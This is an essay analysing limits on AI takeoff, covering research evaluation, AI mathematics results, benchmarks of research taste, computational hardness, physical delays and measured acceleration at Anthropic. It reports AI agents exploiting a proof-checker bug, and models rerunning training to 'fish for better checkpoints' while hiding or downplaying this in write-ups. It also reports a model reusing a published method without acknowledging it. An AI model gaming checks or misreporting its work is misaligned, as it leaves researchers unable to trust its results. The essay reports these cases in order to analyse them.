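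### The evaluation problem

A system that improves itself needs to tell a better successor from a worse one. Up to human level, developers can compare its work with people's. Genewein and colleagues point out that above that level, comparison with human solutions becomes impossible, or at least too slow to provide the feedback that training needs. They call this the evaluation problem and think it could make self-improvement stall or degenerate.

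When real improvements are rare, even a fairly accurate judge can accept mostly bad changes. Suppose a judge of proposed changes to an AI system is right about 90% of the good ones and 90% of the bad ones. If half the proposals are real improvements, 90% of the changes it accepts will be improvements. But if research has become so hard that only one proposal in 100 is a real improvement, the judge will accept on average 0.9 good changes and 9.9 bad ones from every 100 proposals. Only 8% of the accepted changes will be improvements, and generating more proposals won't raise that share. Asking the judge again helps only if it doesn't repeat its mistakes. If one proof in 100 were valid, a proof checker that accepted every valid proof and only one in a million invalid ones would keep the valid share of accepted proofs above 99.9%.

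Genewein and colleagues suggest two ways to get better feedback. Developers could generate tests automatically, for example by having AI systems compete or set problems for one another, though these tests may measure only skill at particular tasks. Developers could also judge systems by an open-ended goal such as scientific progress, but results would come rarely, making evaluation slow and noisy.

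AI systems might also police the tests. In the simulated mathematics conference where agents exploited a bug in the proof checker, several others pointed out the cheating without being told to. They tried to alert the organisers and eventually staged a boycott. The researchers who ran the simulation think these agents could have contained the cheating if they had been able to penalise it. Even then, agents might collude or persuade one another that a trick is legitimate.

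### The abstraction barrier and the 1911 test

Better feedback would not help a system that could not form the concept it needed. Alexander Lerchner argues that an abstraction barrier would confine systems trained on human writing to human concepts. His reason is that computation only manipulates symbols, and discovering a new basic concept takes an experiencing agent who can connect symbols to the physical world.

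Many philosophers would reject that premise, but a more modest form of the hypothesis doesn't need it. Current models inherit concepts such as force and causality from text, so they have had little training in extracting new ones from raw observations. Their rapid gains on benchmarks might then reflect mastery of what people already understand, and progress could slow once they had to go beyond that. Genewein and colleagues add that someone would have to check any new concept against reality. If the barrier holds, progress may therefore move at the pace of empirical science rather than that of computing.

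AlphaZero is some evidence against a strong form of the barrier, because it found unfamiliar strategies without studying human games. But it learned in a simulated world with exact rules and a clear winner.

Demis Hassabis has proposed a more direct test, which is to train a system only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it can derive general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. This is much easier than starting from pre-Newtonian science, because by 1911 Einstein had already published special relativity and the idea that gravity is locally indistinguishable from acceleration. Mathematicians had worked out the geometry of curved spaces, and astronomers knew that Mercury's orbit departed slightly from Newton's predictions.

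To pass, a system would have to recognise that these pieces belonged together and that gravity could be the curvature of spacetime. Doing so would be strong evidence of scientific judgement, but weaker evidence against Lerchner's argument, because mathematicians had already developed the concept of curvature.

A failure would be hard to interpret too. Far less text survives from before 1911 than goes into a modern model, so the system might fail for lack of data. The test would also have to exclude later commentary, and the prompt could give away too much. For example, "Find a theory of gravity consistent with special relativity" contains a good part of Einstein's insight. Examiners can mark this test only because they know the answer, and they would not know it for an undiscovered theory.

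### Mathematics in 2026

A recent result in mathematics tests the distinction between answering questions and asking them. In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs of points can lie exactly one unit apart when *n* points are placed on a plane, and conjectured that the maximum is only slightly more than *n*. An OpenAI model disproved this in May 2026 by finding arrangements with far more pairs. *Solving maths won’t solve intelligence* quotes the mathematician Tim Gowers as saying he would have recommended the model's paper to a leading journal "without any hesitation" if a person had written it.

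On 6 October OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, which solved or made progress on 372 problems. Retraction Watch reported that OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day over a sign error. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *New Math from OpenAI* that the model had attempted about 4,000 problems, mostly from a single prompt.

The model therefore made progress on about 9% of them. It usually made only one attempt at each problem, and a longer effort might make progress on many of the other 91%. OpenAI's system, by comparison, worked on the Navier–Stokes problem for 88 hours. The 9% measures what one model could do with little effort in October 2026, not the proportion of mathematics that AI can solve.

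Another count covers the problems mathematicians care about most. *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, a December 2026 post by the LessWrong user djbinder, ranks open problems by how often papers mention them. It counts 32 of the top 100 as resolved in the previous six months, more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025. The earlier record for a single year was four.

These results strongly suggest that AI can solve more than just the problems people have neglected. Counterexamples, which are sometimes easier to search for than proofs, are a minority of the results. Among the 300 most-discussed problems, djbinder found that counterexamples made up a fifth of AI's results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

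However, people had already stated every problem on the list, so counting how many AI has solved doesn't show whether it can think of problems worth adding. The Simons Foundation's *Fields Medalist Terence Tao on Artificial Intelligence and Why We Do Math* (2026) describes a talk in which Tao divided problem solving into several stages and said that AI was pretty good at one of them, providing and verifying a proof.

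### Ord's case for asking the right questions

Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford University, thinks the missing part is the most important. In *Mathematics is Much More than Proof*, he compares the automation of proof with two earlier changes. Eminent mathematicians once spent about half their working lives on calculations that machines now do. Software later took over much of the manipulation of formulas. Mathematicians moved on to other work both times, and Ord thinks they could do so again by asking deep questions and opening new fields.

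He argues that there are too many possible questions to examine one by one. A line of 80 characters drawn from 50 symbols can be written in 50<sup>80</sup>, or about 10<sup>136</sup>, ways. Most are gibberish, but if one in 10<sup>50</sup> made sense, 10<sup>86</sup> statements would remain. A machine that settled a million of them every second for 100 trillion years would get through only about 3 × 10<sup>27</sup>. Even a perfect judge of which questions are interesting would not have time to look at them all, so a good mathematician must find important questions without first generating the unimportant ones.

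The number of possible proofs also grows very rapidly with length, yet AI systems have learned to find good proofs without trying them all. So a large search space doesn't by itself mean that they can't learn to find questions. Ord's argument about training is stronger. A proof checker lets a system practise millions of times and learn from the results, but nobody has a good benchmark or reward for asking questions. Unless models pick up the skill from reading mathematics or practising proofs, it is hard to see how they would learn it.

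Ord also tries to measure a question's contribution in bits, the units of information. If a theorem takes 200 bits to state, the corresponding yes-or-no question already contains 199 of them, and the answer adds only one. So a question can carry a lot of information, but bits are a poor measure of work. Settling the Riemann hypothesis would also add only one bit, and mathematicians have not managed it in 167 years.

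Ord thinks new fields matter even more, because they let people ask questions that nobody could previously express. Probability theory, for example, gave mathematicians the concepts of expectation and variance. The key ideas behind curved and higher-dimensional geometry were simple enough to explain to Euclid in an afternoon, yet people took another two thousand years to think of them. Ord also thinks the returns to proving theorems within a field diminish after a few decades, and that new fields restore them. If AI research works the same way, a system that could only exploit existing approaches would speed through them and then slow down.

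Ord finds "very little evidence" that current AI systems can do this work, but says they might very quickly learn to. In a July 2026 interview with Rob Wiblin, he said that recursive self-improvement probably wouldn't cause an intelligence explosion and that AGI could easily be more than a decade away.

### Patel's reply

In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) accepts most of Ord's description but draws the opposite conclusion about takeoff. AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without being able to ask powerful questions, so he thinks lacking that ability may not hold it back much elsewhere.

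Patel argues that mathematics and AI research value different things. Mathematicians want to understand concepts, and many individual conjectures matter mainly because they may lead to new theory. AI companies want a training recipe that works, even if nobody can explain it, and he says the last 15 years of progress in deep learning have needed little new theory. Answering thousands of small, well-scoped questions would therefore be worth much more to an AI company than to mathematics.

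Google researchers introduced the transformer in 2017, but attention, its central mechanism, already existed. Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, thinks someone could have invented the transformer two years earlier by combining available ideas. A tireless system that had read everything might find such combinations sooner.

This is a good reply to the claim that AI must open new fields before it can improve itself. It is less successful in showing that AI research will follow mathematics. A computer can check most proofs with little compute, but testing a training method requires training a model, so a system can't go through a million failed training runs the way it can go through a million failed proofs. The components of the transformer were available in 2015 along with many others, and researchers still had to decide which combinations to test. Research taste, the skill of choosing worthwhile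 questions and experiments and interpreting the results, would therefore limit progress even on well-scoped goals.

### Taste on a problem that someone else has chosen

*TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) provides the best evidence that AI is acquiring part of this skill. The benchmark gives a model a fixed research problem in AI and measures how well it designs experiments and learns from them. A separate AI agent writes all the code, so a model can't compensate for poor judgement with better programming. Sherburn measures taste by how much experimental compute a researcher needs, so one who matches an expert's score with half the compute has twice the taste.

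Twenty-four human experts attempted the eight tasks, with at least two on each, and Sherburn used the best human attempt at each task as the baseline. Claude Opus 5.5, the best of 20 models, beat that baseline with a multiplier of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). It cost about one thirtieth as much per run as the experts did on average.

A researcher with 2.3 times an expert's research taste could do with 1,000 chips what the expert does with 2,300. Better taste would therefore ease the shortage of computing power for experiments without new hardware.

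The rate of improvement is less clear. Frontier models' taste has doubled about every three months since December 2025 when measured by the compute multiplier, compared with every 14 months before that. Using final scores, Sherburn found a steady doubling time of 14.6 months. One possible reason for the difference is that experts' scores flatten as they use more compute, so a model that scored slightly higher would appear to have saved an enormous amount of compute.

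The tasks are also small. A run could use at most 40 hours on an Nvidia H100 chip, or roughly 6 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations, which is less than a millionth of a training run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations. TasteVal therefore doesn't show whether a model can tell which small-scale findings will hold up at large scale. And since the problem is given, it doesn't test how well a model chooses problems.

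*TASTE*, a benchmark with a similar name, comes closer to testing that choice. To build it, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked experienced AI safety researchers to compare research proposals, discuss their disagreements and revise their scores. They kept 92 pairs on which researchers felt strongly. They estimate that a human researcher would agree with the preferred choice 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5 agreed 60% of the time, and guessing would give 50%.

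With 92 pairs, the margin of error on Fable 5's score is about ten percentage points, so the model may have done little better than guessing. The benchmark also measures agreement with researchers, who can be wrong about which projects will succeed, so a model with better judgement than theirs would lose marks whenever it disagreed with them.

### Inventing a method

Epoch AI tested a longer stretch of the research process, in which models had to come up with ideas, implement them, analyse the results and keep trying (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had to invent a training technique as good as one from a recent paper they had never seen. In the original technique, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Each of the two models had 3,000 hours of chip time and no internet access.

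On a generous assessment, Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain, apparently by copying older techniques. Its method also slowed training, and when Owen and Bye compared results after similar training times, the figure fell to 15%. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

Both models also made their results look better than they were. They repeated nearly identical training runs so that chance would eventually produce a higher score. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" and mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, while Sol left its reruns out of its write-up. Researchers would have to check all such work carefully, which would reduce the time that automation saves.

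Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, did better but still fell short of the human paper, which they had probably read during training. Astra rebuilt part of the published method without acknowledging it, and Fable 5.1 started to implement it but gave up after several disappointing experiments. So besides being short of ideas, the models struggled to carry out a good one and to persist with it when early results were poor.

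The evaluation covers one innovation and uses a published success as the comparison. Many human projects fail too, and a capable team with the same budget might not have matched the paper's result. Even so, the task was hard despite having a numerical score that reliably measured success.

### Two research questions without a score

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, did not use a score. They took the central questions of two papers submitted to a leading AI conference but not yet public. One was about the personas language models adopt and how to control them, and the other was about how to detect that data in a table no longer resembles the data a model learned from. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 in model credits and additional computing power for experiments. The original researchers then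 reviewed the agent's paper as they would a conference submission.

They rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents did all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments and repairs to their computing environment, although nearly all the collaborators surveyed beforehand had expected them to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. The agents also proposed initial hypotheses much like those of the human researchers, but dropped the most promising ones after weak tests on small, hand-picked or artificial data.

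One agent planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other tried several signals, found that none worked and concluded that no working signal existed. Viet Nguyen, one of the reviewers, called this conclusion "a huge leap". Both agents finished with more than half of their model credits unspent.

The agents had access to AI reviewers, whose criticisms overlapped a good deal with those of the human experts. Their own reviewing agent never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds. The agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats, although they needed to start again with better data. The reviews listed fatal flaws among minor ones, and the agents gave both much the same weight.

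If AI reviewers can recognise bad research more reliably than AI agents can produce good research, developers might improve the agents by training them on the reviewers' verdicts. But Kirgis and colleagues had only two papers, both bad, so they could not tell whether the reviewers could distinguish good papers from bad ones or would have rejected any paper.

The human reviewers may have been harsher because they knew that AI had written the papers and because they had their own preferred answers. When one project was repeated with GPT-5.6 Sol and different agent software, nearly all the failures recurred. Narayanan, a co-author, has said that these weaknesses could disappear soon, and he gives them little weight in his own argument against an intelligence explosion.

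### Which problems have yielded

| Problem | Result by December 2026 | How people judge success |
|---|---|---|
| Settling a conjecture that someone has stated | AI has solved many, some of them famous | A proof, which a computer can often check |
| Engineering for an AI research project | Agents completed it in both projects that Kirgis and colleagues studied | The programs and experiments run |
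| Designing small experiments on a given problem | The best model beat the best human attempts | A score for a given amount of compute |
| Inventing a training method to match a recent human one | The best model new to the method achieved 15% of the gain | Test scores after training |
| Choosing between research proposals | A model matched researchers' preferences 60% of the time, against 77% for people | Expert opinion |
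| Answering an open research question in AI | Experts rejected both attempts | Expert review |
| Opening a new field of mathematics | Ord found very little evidence of the ability | Decades of use by other mathematicians |

AI has mostly solved problems with fast, reliable checks first, but the training method shows that this pattern doesn't always hold. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* gives another part of the explanation, which is that AI does best when it can reach a solution through many small improvements, and less well when the task depends on a clever overall idea. Developers can build many kinds of software piece by piece, but careful refinement may not rescue a poor research idea.

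Several of the failures involve models that have already been replaced, and performance on loosely defined work is rising too. In February, Anson Ho of Epoch AI tried to automate his own job and found that AI failed every task. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that by October the best models scored 65% on a larger collection of Epoch's work, which included planning research projects. The two sets of tasks differ, so the comparison gives only a rough idea of the pace of improvement.

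### How much delay could one slow skill cause?

A skill that improves slowly could delay takeoff even if everything else improves quickly. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) models this by dividing AI research into three steps. Researchers first look for improvements in small experiments. They then try the best one at full scale, where only part of the gain may survive. In the model, "transfer" is the share that survives. Finally, a better test score has to correspond to something people want, such as a more useful system, and "validity" is the strength of that connection.

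Suppose a method brings a 20% gain in small experiments, half of it survives at full scale, and half of that corresponds to real value:

20% × 0.5 × 0.5 = 5%

Perfect transfer would raise the result only to 10%. To exceed that, AI would have to find larger gains in small experiments or get better at judging which test scores matter.

Large training runs show whether a prediction about transfer was right, so AI can learn from them. Feedback on validity is much poorer, because an AI may score well by exploiting a flaw in the test, and its real usefulness may become clear only after months of use. In the model, AI's judgement of transfer is therefore assumed to improve by 3 standard deviations for each year of progress at the 2025 pace, but its judgement of validity by only 0.5. If these are standard deviations of skill among human researchers, an improvement of 3 would move a median researcher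 into the top 1 in 740. Judgement of validity would take six years of progress at the 2025 pace to improve that much.

If both skills improve at the faster rate, the model predicts that AI will outperform top experts in June 2027. If validity improves at the slower rate, which is a sixth as fast, the date moves to February 2029. The delay is only 20 months because AI progress accelerates in the model, so one calendar year can contain several years of progress at the 2025 pace.

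Disagreement about a single skill can account for much of the gap between forecasts, but weak judgement doesn't necessarily mean a takeoff lasting decades. Nobody has measured the 0.5, however. If AI's judgement of validity barely improved without feedback from the real world, the delay could be far longer.

### Data that only deployment can supply

In *The Goodhart Singularity*, an essay that ronbodkin quotes, Tom Reed argues that much of this feedback does not exist yet. He expects the data for superintelligence "in most non-coding domains" to become available only when AI is at work throughout the economy. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being reliable once people optimise for it. For example, a laboratory could train a model on simulated management decisions until it scored very well, but the model might have learned only how the simulator behaves.

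Reed's exception for coding matters because it leaves the software feedback loop largely intact. AI could still become extremely good at programming, and perhaps at much of AI research, inside the companies that develop it. His claim concerns whether that skill carries over to law, teaching, medicine and business. If each of these fields needs its own data from real use, superintelligence won't arrive until employers and regulators allow AI to be used there and the consequences of its decisions appear. Using AI in a thousand schools at once would supply more data than using it in one, but a school year's results would still take a year to appear.

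The length of this wait depends on how much experience a system needs. If automated research produced systems that learned as efficiently as people, a few hundred placements might be enough, because developers could copy the trained systems. Reed's bottleneck would then last about as long as a human apprenticeship. If systems needed as much data as today's do, the bottleneck could last as long as AI took to spread through the economy.

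## Limits set by computation and by the physical world

Some problems would remain beyond an AI system even if it had good judgement and plenty of data. The number of possible solutions to check can grow faster than any supply of chips, and a drug trial has to last as long as patients take to respond to the drug.

### Exponential search

A lock with *n* on-off switches has 2<sup>*n*</sup> combinations. If only one combination opens it and a close guess gives no hint, a computer that can try 10<sup>18</sup> combinations can open a lock with about 60 switches. A thousand times the computing power raises that to only about 70, because 2<sup>10</sup> is 1,024, and another thousandfold increase raises it to about 80. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, the computer can handle just over three more switches each year.

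Most real problems give hints, but often nobody knows how to use them well. In Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow imagines that Meta asks an employee to find 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Checking a proposed group means looking up 44,850 friendships, which takes a computer almost no time. Finding such a group is far harder, because nobody knows a method significantly faster than trying every possible group of 300. Tens of thousands of other problems are equivalent to this one, so a fast method for any of them would give a fast method for all.

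### The refuted hypothesis

The standard example of these problems is 3-SAT. It starts with *n* variables, each either true or false, and a list of conditions on them. A typical condition is "*x* is true, or *y* is true, or *z* is false", and no condition involves more than three variables. The task is to find out whether some assignment of true and false to the variables meets all the conditions.

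Before October 2026, the best general methods for 3-SAT took about 2<sup>0.386*n*</sup> steps for *n* variables. That is far fewer than the 2<sup>*n*</sup> needed to try every assignment, but a thousand times the computing power still added only about 26 variables. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that every method for 3-SAT needs at least 2<sup>*cn*</sup> steps for some fixed *c* above zero. If so, a thousandfold increase in computing power would add at most a fixed number of variables, whatever the method.

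AI proved the hypothesis false. OpenAI announced its refutation on 26 October, in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. Anthropic followed with *A 2<sup>o(n)</sup> Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), whose central method an internal Claude model had found ten days earlier without human input. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives the new running time. Apart from a factor that grows much more slowly, it is

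2<sup>O(*n* log log *n* / √log *n*)</sup>

The O allows for an unspecified constant. Whatever its value, the exponent grows slightly more slowly than *n*, so for large enough problems it falls below *cn* for any fixed *c*.

A slower-growing exponent can make extra compute far more valuable. Take an imaginary method that needs only 2<sup>√*n*</sup> steps:

| Steps the computer can take | Largest *n* if the cost is 2<sup>*n*</sup> | Largest *n* if the cost is 2<sup>√*n*</sup> |
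|---|---|---|
| 2<sup>60</sup>, about 10<sup>18</sup> | 60 | 3,600 |
| 2<sup>70</sup>, about 1,000 times as many | 70 | 4,900 |
| 2<sup>80</sup>, about 1,000,000 times as many | 80 | 6,400 |

The first thousandfold increase now adds 1,300 variables and the next adds 1,500.

Nobody has a 2<sup>√*n*</sup> method for 3-SAT. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, point out that the new methods are only "slightly subexponential". A 2<sup>√*n*</sup> method would also refute the Satisfiability Hypothesis, an older conjecture from 1990 that still stands. Hundreds of published results had relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis to show that other problems are hard, and the paper shows that many of them still hold under the older conjecture with a tiny change in the exponent.

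The improvement also appears only on impractically large inputs. If the unspecified constant is 1 and the logarithms are to base 2, the new formula gives no saving over 2<sup>*n*</sup> at 65,536 variables. It halves the exponent only at 2<sup>256</sup> variables, or about 10<sup>77</sup>, and the observable universe contains roughly 10<sup>80</sup> atoms. More careful estimates are less favorable. Majdoddin (2026), in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, calculates that no algorithm built on the same plan as Anthropic's can beat the older methods on general 3-SAT below about 2<sup>6000</sup> variables. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, writes that OpenAI's algorithm tries every assignment on any input that would fit in a computer's memory.

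The refutation gives AI companies no new practical power. But it shows that a widely assumed limit on computation can turn out to be a gap in human knowledge, and that AI can find the gap. I would not infer from one case that other such limits will soon be disproved.

### P versus NP

Whether P equals NP remains an open question. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as *n*<sup>3</sup>. If the steps grow as *n*<sup>3</sup>, a thousand times the compute handles a problem ten times as large. NP is the class of problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check within the same kind of limit. If P equals NP, a computer can also solve every NP problem within such a limit, including 3-SAT and the search for 300 mutual friends.

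In Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026), Fortnow says he believes that P does not equal NP and that neither a person nor a machine will prove it in his lifetime. A proof would have to rule out every efficient method, including every setting of the weights in every neural network, and he thinks researchers have no good approach. He says OpenAI's release of results on 372 problems brought the question no closer to being settled.

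A reader of the blog objected that AI may soon do the equivalent of centuries of mathematics in months. Proving the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, also required ruling out every alternative, and mathematicians eventually did so with techniques that did not exist when Kepler posed it. The objection seems a fair reply to a prediction about a whole lifetime. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), Fortnow recalls that in 2022 he thought AI was a long way from filling in the details of his proofs, and says he failed to imagine that it would find proofs itself within five years.

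A proof that P does not equal NP would change little in practice, since most computer scientists already work on that assumption. A proof that they are equal might also change little, because the resulting algorithm could be too slow to use.

### Hard in the worst case

All these results concern the hardest problems of a given size, which people seldom need to solve. Engineers routinely check chip designs by solving close relatives of 3-SAT, with formulas that can have millions of variables. The leading programs exploit the considerable structure in these formulas. They try some values, and when those lead to a contradiction, they add a condition that prevents the same mistake. Fortnow says the methods behind the October refutations will never beat these programs. Apart from breaking codes, he finds it increasingly hard to name a practical task that would need P to equal NP.

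Code-breaking is an exception because cryptographers look for problems that are hard in typical cases as well as in the worst ones. If the best attack is to try every key, adding ten bits to the key multiplies the computation needed by about a thousand.

An approximate answer is also often good enough. Genewein and colleagues therefore think we can learn little from theorems about hardness about what a superintelligence could do. Theorems showing that a problem is hard to solve even approximately would be more informative, and AI has recently supplied some. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) describes OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimisation problems, doing even slightly better than a standard approximation method is as hard as the famous search problems above.

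One such problem is to divide a network into two groups with as many links as possible between them. The standard method guarantees about 88% of the best achievable number. If P does not equal NP, no fast method can guarantee more for every network. A program could still reach 99% on the networks that engineers actually have, so this result leaves plenty of room for useful skill.

*Intermediate Superintelligence*, an essay from the time of GPT-4, suggests that the growth of possibilities might also limit how far AI can surpass people. Computers then beat people at multiplication by an enormous margin and at chess by a smaller one, but could not match a competent programmer or novelist. Perhaps the advantage shrinks as problems become more complex because talented people are already close to the best possible performance. The same pattern would appear if computers simply took longer to master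 complex tasks, and the essay leaves both explanations open. AI's progress in programming and mathematics since then favours the second explanation.

### Chaos and prediction

Forecasting runs into a similar problem. In a chaotic system, small errors in the starting measurements grow exponentially. If the initial error is *e* and errors double every *T* days, then after *t* days

error = *e* × 2<sup>*t*/*T*</sup>

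Suppose the error in a weather forecast doubles every day, and the forecast stops being useful when the error reaches a thousand times its initial size. The forecast then lasts 10 days. Instruments a thousand times as precise extend it to 20 days, and another thousandfold improvement extends it to 30. Each improvement adds the same 10 days, although it probably costs far more than the one before. The gains are smaller in the real atmosphere, because very small disturbances grow faster than large ones.

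A more intelligent forecaster could build a better model of the atmosphere, but even a perfect model would start from imperfect measurements. Genewein and colleagues list finite measurement precision among the limits that apply even to superintelligence.

How much this matters depends on how quickly errors double. The orbits of the inner planets are chaotic too, but errors in predicting them take millions of years to double, so astronomers can predict eclipses centuries ahead. Nobody has a comparable figure for economies or societies, and people may also change their behaviour when they hear a forecast.

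Long forecasts are often unnecessary, because a system that can keep measuring and adjusting needs to predict only a short way ahead. A pilot, for example, keeps correcting course and doesn't need to predict every gust on the route. Averages can also be predictable when details are not, which is why we know that next winter will be colder than next summer. Chaos is therefore mainly a problem for plans that depend on a long and exact chain of events.

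### Work that has to wait

Other delays come from the time that physical processes take. Amdahl's law, which Anthropic applied to its code reviews, covers these delays too. If a share *f* of a project's time cannot be shortened and the rest goes *s* times as fast, then

speed-up = 1 ÷ (*f* + (1 − *f*) ÷ *s*)

As *s* grows, the speed-up approaches 1 ÷ *f*. If 30% of a project's time cannot be shortened, it can never go more than 3.3 times as fast:

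| Share of time that cannot be shortened | Speed-up if the rest goes 10 times as fast | Speed-up if the rest goes 100 times as fast | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 10% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 1% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

The project in the first row has nearly reached its limit once AI thinks a hundred times as fast as people. An even faster AI would gain almost nothing unless it reduced the 30%.

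Medicine has some of the longest waits. A Phase 3 trial, which tests whether a treatment works in a large group of patients, often takes years. Rentosertib, a drug for lung scarring that Insilico Medicine found with AI, still has to pass one. Even if AI had designed the drug in an afternoon, patients would have to take it long enough to show whether it slowed the scarring. A takeoff lasting only a few months could begin and end during a single trial.

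AI may also produce ideas faster than laboratories can test them. Genewein and colleagues think it could quickly propose new physical laws or biological mechanisms, but confirming them would still take as long as the experiments do.

Science can still speed up while the backlog of untested ideas grows. A laboratory that produces twice as many hypotheses as before and tests 50% more makes faster progress, even though it leaves more hypotheses untested.

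### Cotra's yardstick

In *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) proposes a question for comparing views on how much these delays matter. If in 2028 AI can do all the intellectual work of the scientists and engineers in fields such as batteries, materials, robotics and spacecraft, how many years of progress, at the average pace of the last 20 years, will these fields then make in each calendar year?

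People who expect a fast takeoff think that AI will first improve itself for some months, while physical technology hardly changes. They expect the resulting superintelligence to need only months, weeks or even days to create technologies that would have taken people centuries. On the slower view, AI also speeds up its own development, but only once machines have automated the physical work behind it, such as making chips. Physical technology improves visibly along the way, and the world still becomes unrecognisable within years.

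Many people who worry less about AI expect no takeoff by this measure. They think automation might speed up science modestly, or might only keep it from slowing down. Some expect AGI to add half a percentage point to economic growth, or only to sustain the 2% growth that leading economies already have.

Cotra thinks this disagreement underlies many others, including the one over whether a single country could use AI to dominate the rest. A six-month lead in AI would be decisive if it brought a lead of centuries in weapons. The answer also affects how much people could gain by slowing AI down. If the people who expect the fastest progress are right, even a delay of a year or two would give societies time to absorb the technology of 2100 before that of 2200 arrived.

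By Amdahl's law, the steps in research that nobody can shorten limit how much faster the whole process can go. To make 100 years of progress in one year, those steps can take up no more than 1% of the time research takes today. To make 200 years of progress in a month, research has to go 2,400 times as fast, so those steps must take less than four hours for every year that the work takes now. Few laboratories or factories work like that today, so those who expect such speeds have to assume that a superintelligence would replace current methods with quite different ones.

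### How researchers could wait less

That assumption is not unreasonable, because the 30% in the earlier example describes how people currently do a project, and they might be able to do it another way.

Simulation can replace some slow experiments. AlphaFold's predictions of protein structures, for example, have spared biologists many laboratory measurements. But simulation is reliable only where someone has checked it against reality, and it can require impractical amounts of computation. The resources needed to simulate interacting electrons exactly generally grow exponentially with the number of electrons, so chemists use approximations, which work very well for some molecules and badly for others.

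Researchers can also run experiments side by side. A thousand one-day tests would take almost three years one after another, but 1,000 laboratories could do them all in a day if no test depends on the result of another. If there are ten rounds of tests and each needs the results of the last, the work takes at least ten days however many laboratories take part. Someone would also have to build and equip the laboratories. And if a search has 2<sup>*n*</sup> possibilities, having a thousand times as many laboratories increases the largest *n* they can search in the same time by only about 10.

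Choosing better tests is probably the most promising way to save time. If a disease has 1,000 possible explanations and exactly one is right, a researcher who tests them one at a time will need about 500 tests on average. If each test could rule out half of the remaining explanations, ten would be enough. Real experiments rarely divide the possibilities so evenly, but an AI that had read the whole literature might come closer than people do.

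Choosing better drugs to test would help medicine even if no trial became shorter. If AI raised the share of drugs that succeed in trials from one in ten to five in ten, the same number of trials would produce five times as many successful drugs.

How much AI could save this way depends on what researchers have already missed. *Intermediate Superintelligence* describes two possibilities for AI research. If progress comes mostly from a steady series of small results, each needed for the next, a superintelligence might be only three times as productive as people. If people routinely overlook breakthroughs that existing data would support, it might be a thousand times as productive.

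The essay cites two discoveries that suggest people overlook things. Evidence for natural selection was plentiful for centuries before Darwin, and physicists think general relativity might have come much later without Einstein, because the observations of the time did not require it. Even so, the essay predicts that a million Einsteins on one project would spend much of their time on routine work or waiting for results.

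### Abilities and effects

A superintelligence would have to outperform human experts, who face the same mathematical and physical limits. They can't solve the hardest 3-SAT problems or forecast a storm a year ahead. A machine that also failed at these tasks could still far outperform them at nearly everything else. The limits of search and prediction rule out an all-powerful machine, but they don't make takeoff unlikely.

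Physical delays can slow the growth of AI's abilities in a few ways. AI may need new chips, which factories take time to make, or data that only real use can provide. If an abstraction barrier exists, AI may also have to test new concepts against reality. Where none of these limits applies, as in mathematics and much of programming, abilities could keep rising while the physical world changed slowly.

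Genewein and colleagues' definition of superintelligence requires a machine to do in a year or less what tens of thousands of experts could do in ten. By Amdahl's law, that is impossible for any project in which more than a tenth of the experts' time is unavoidable waiting, as it often would be in drug development. One way around this difficulty is to compare only the thinking. A machine that designed better drugs and trials than any group of experts would then count as superintelligent in medicine before any of its drugs reached patients.

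The effects of a superintelligence would reach some fields much sooner than others. Software can spread in hours, so an AI that finds security flaws can help or harm people almost immediately, but a new material needs factories and a new drug needs trials. How soon people noticed the superintelligence would depend a good deal on what it was used for.

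## Is AI progress already accelerating?

If AI is speeding up AI research, the effect should appear first inside the leading companies, because they use models they have not yet released. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, is the most detailed attempt to measure it. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use its models for free.

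METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The conclusion covers only well-specified tasks. AP (2026) left out this limit when it reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier.

### The measured pace

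The main public evidence comes from AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR estimated that Anthropic's models gained points 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before it, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

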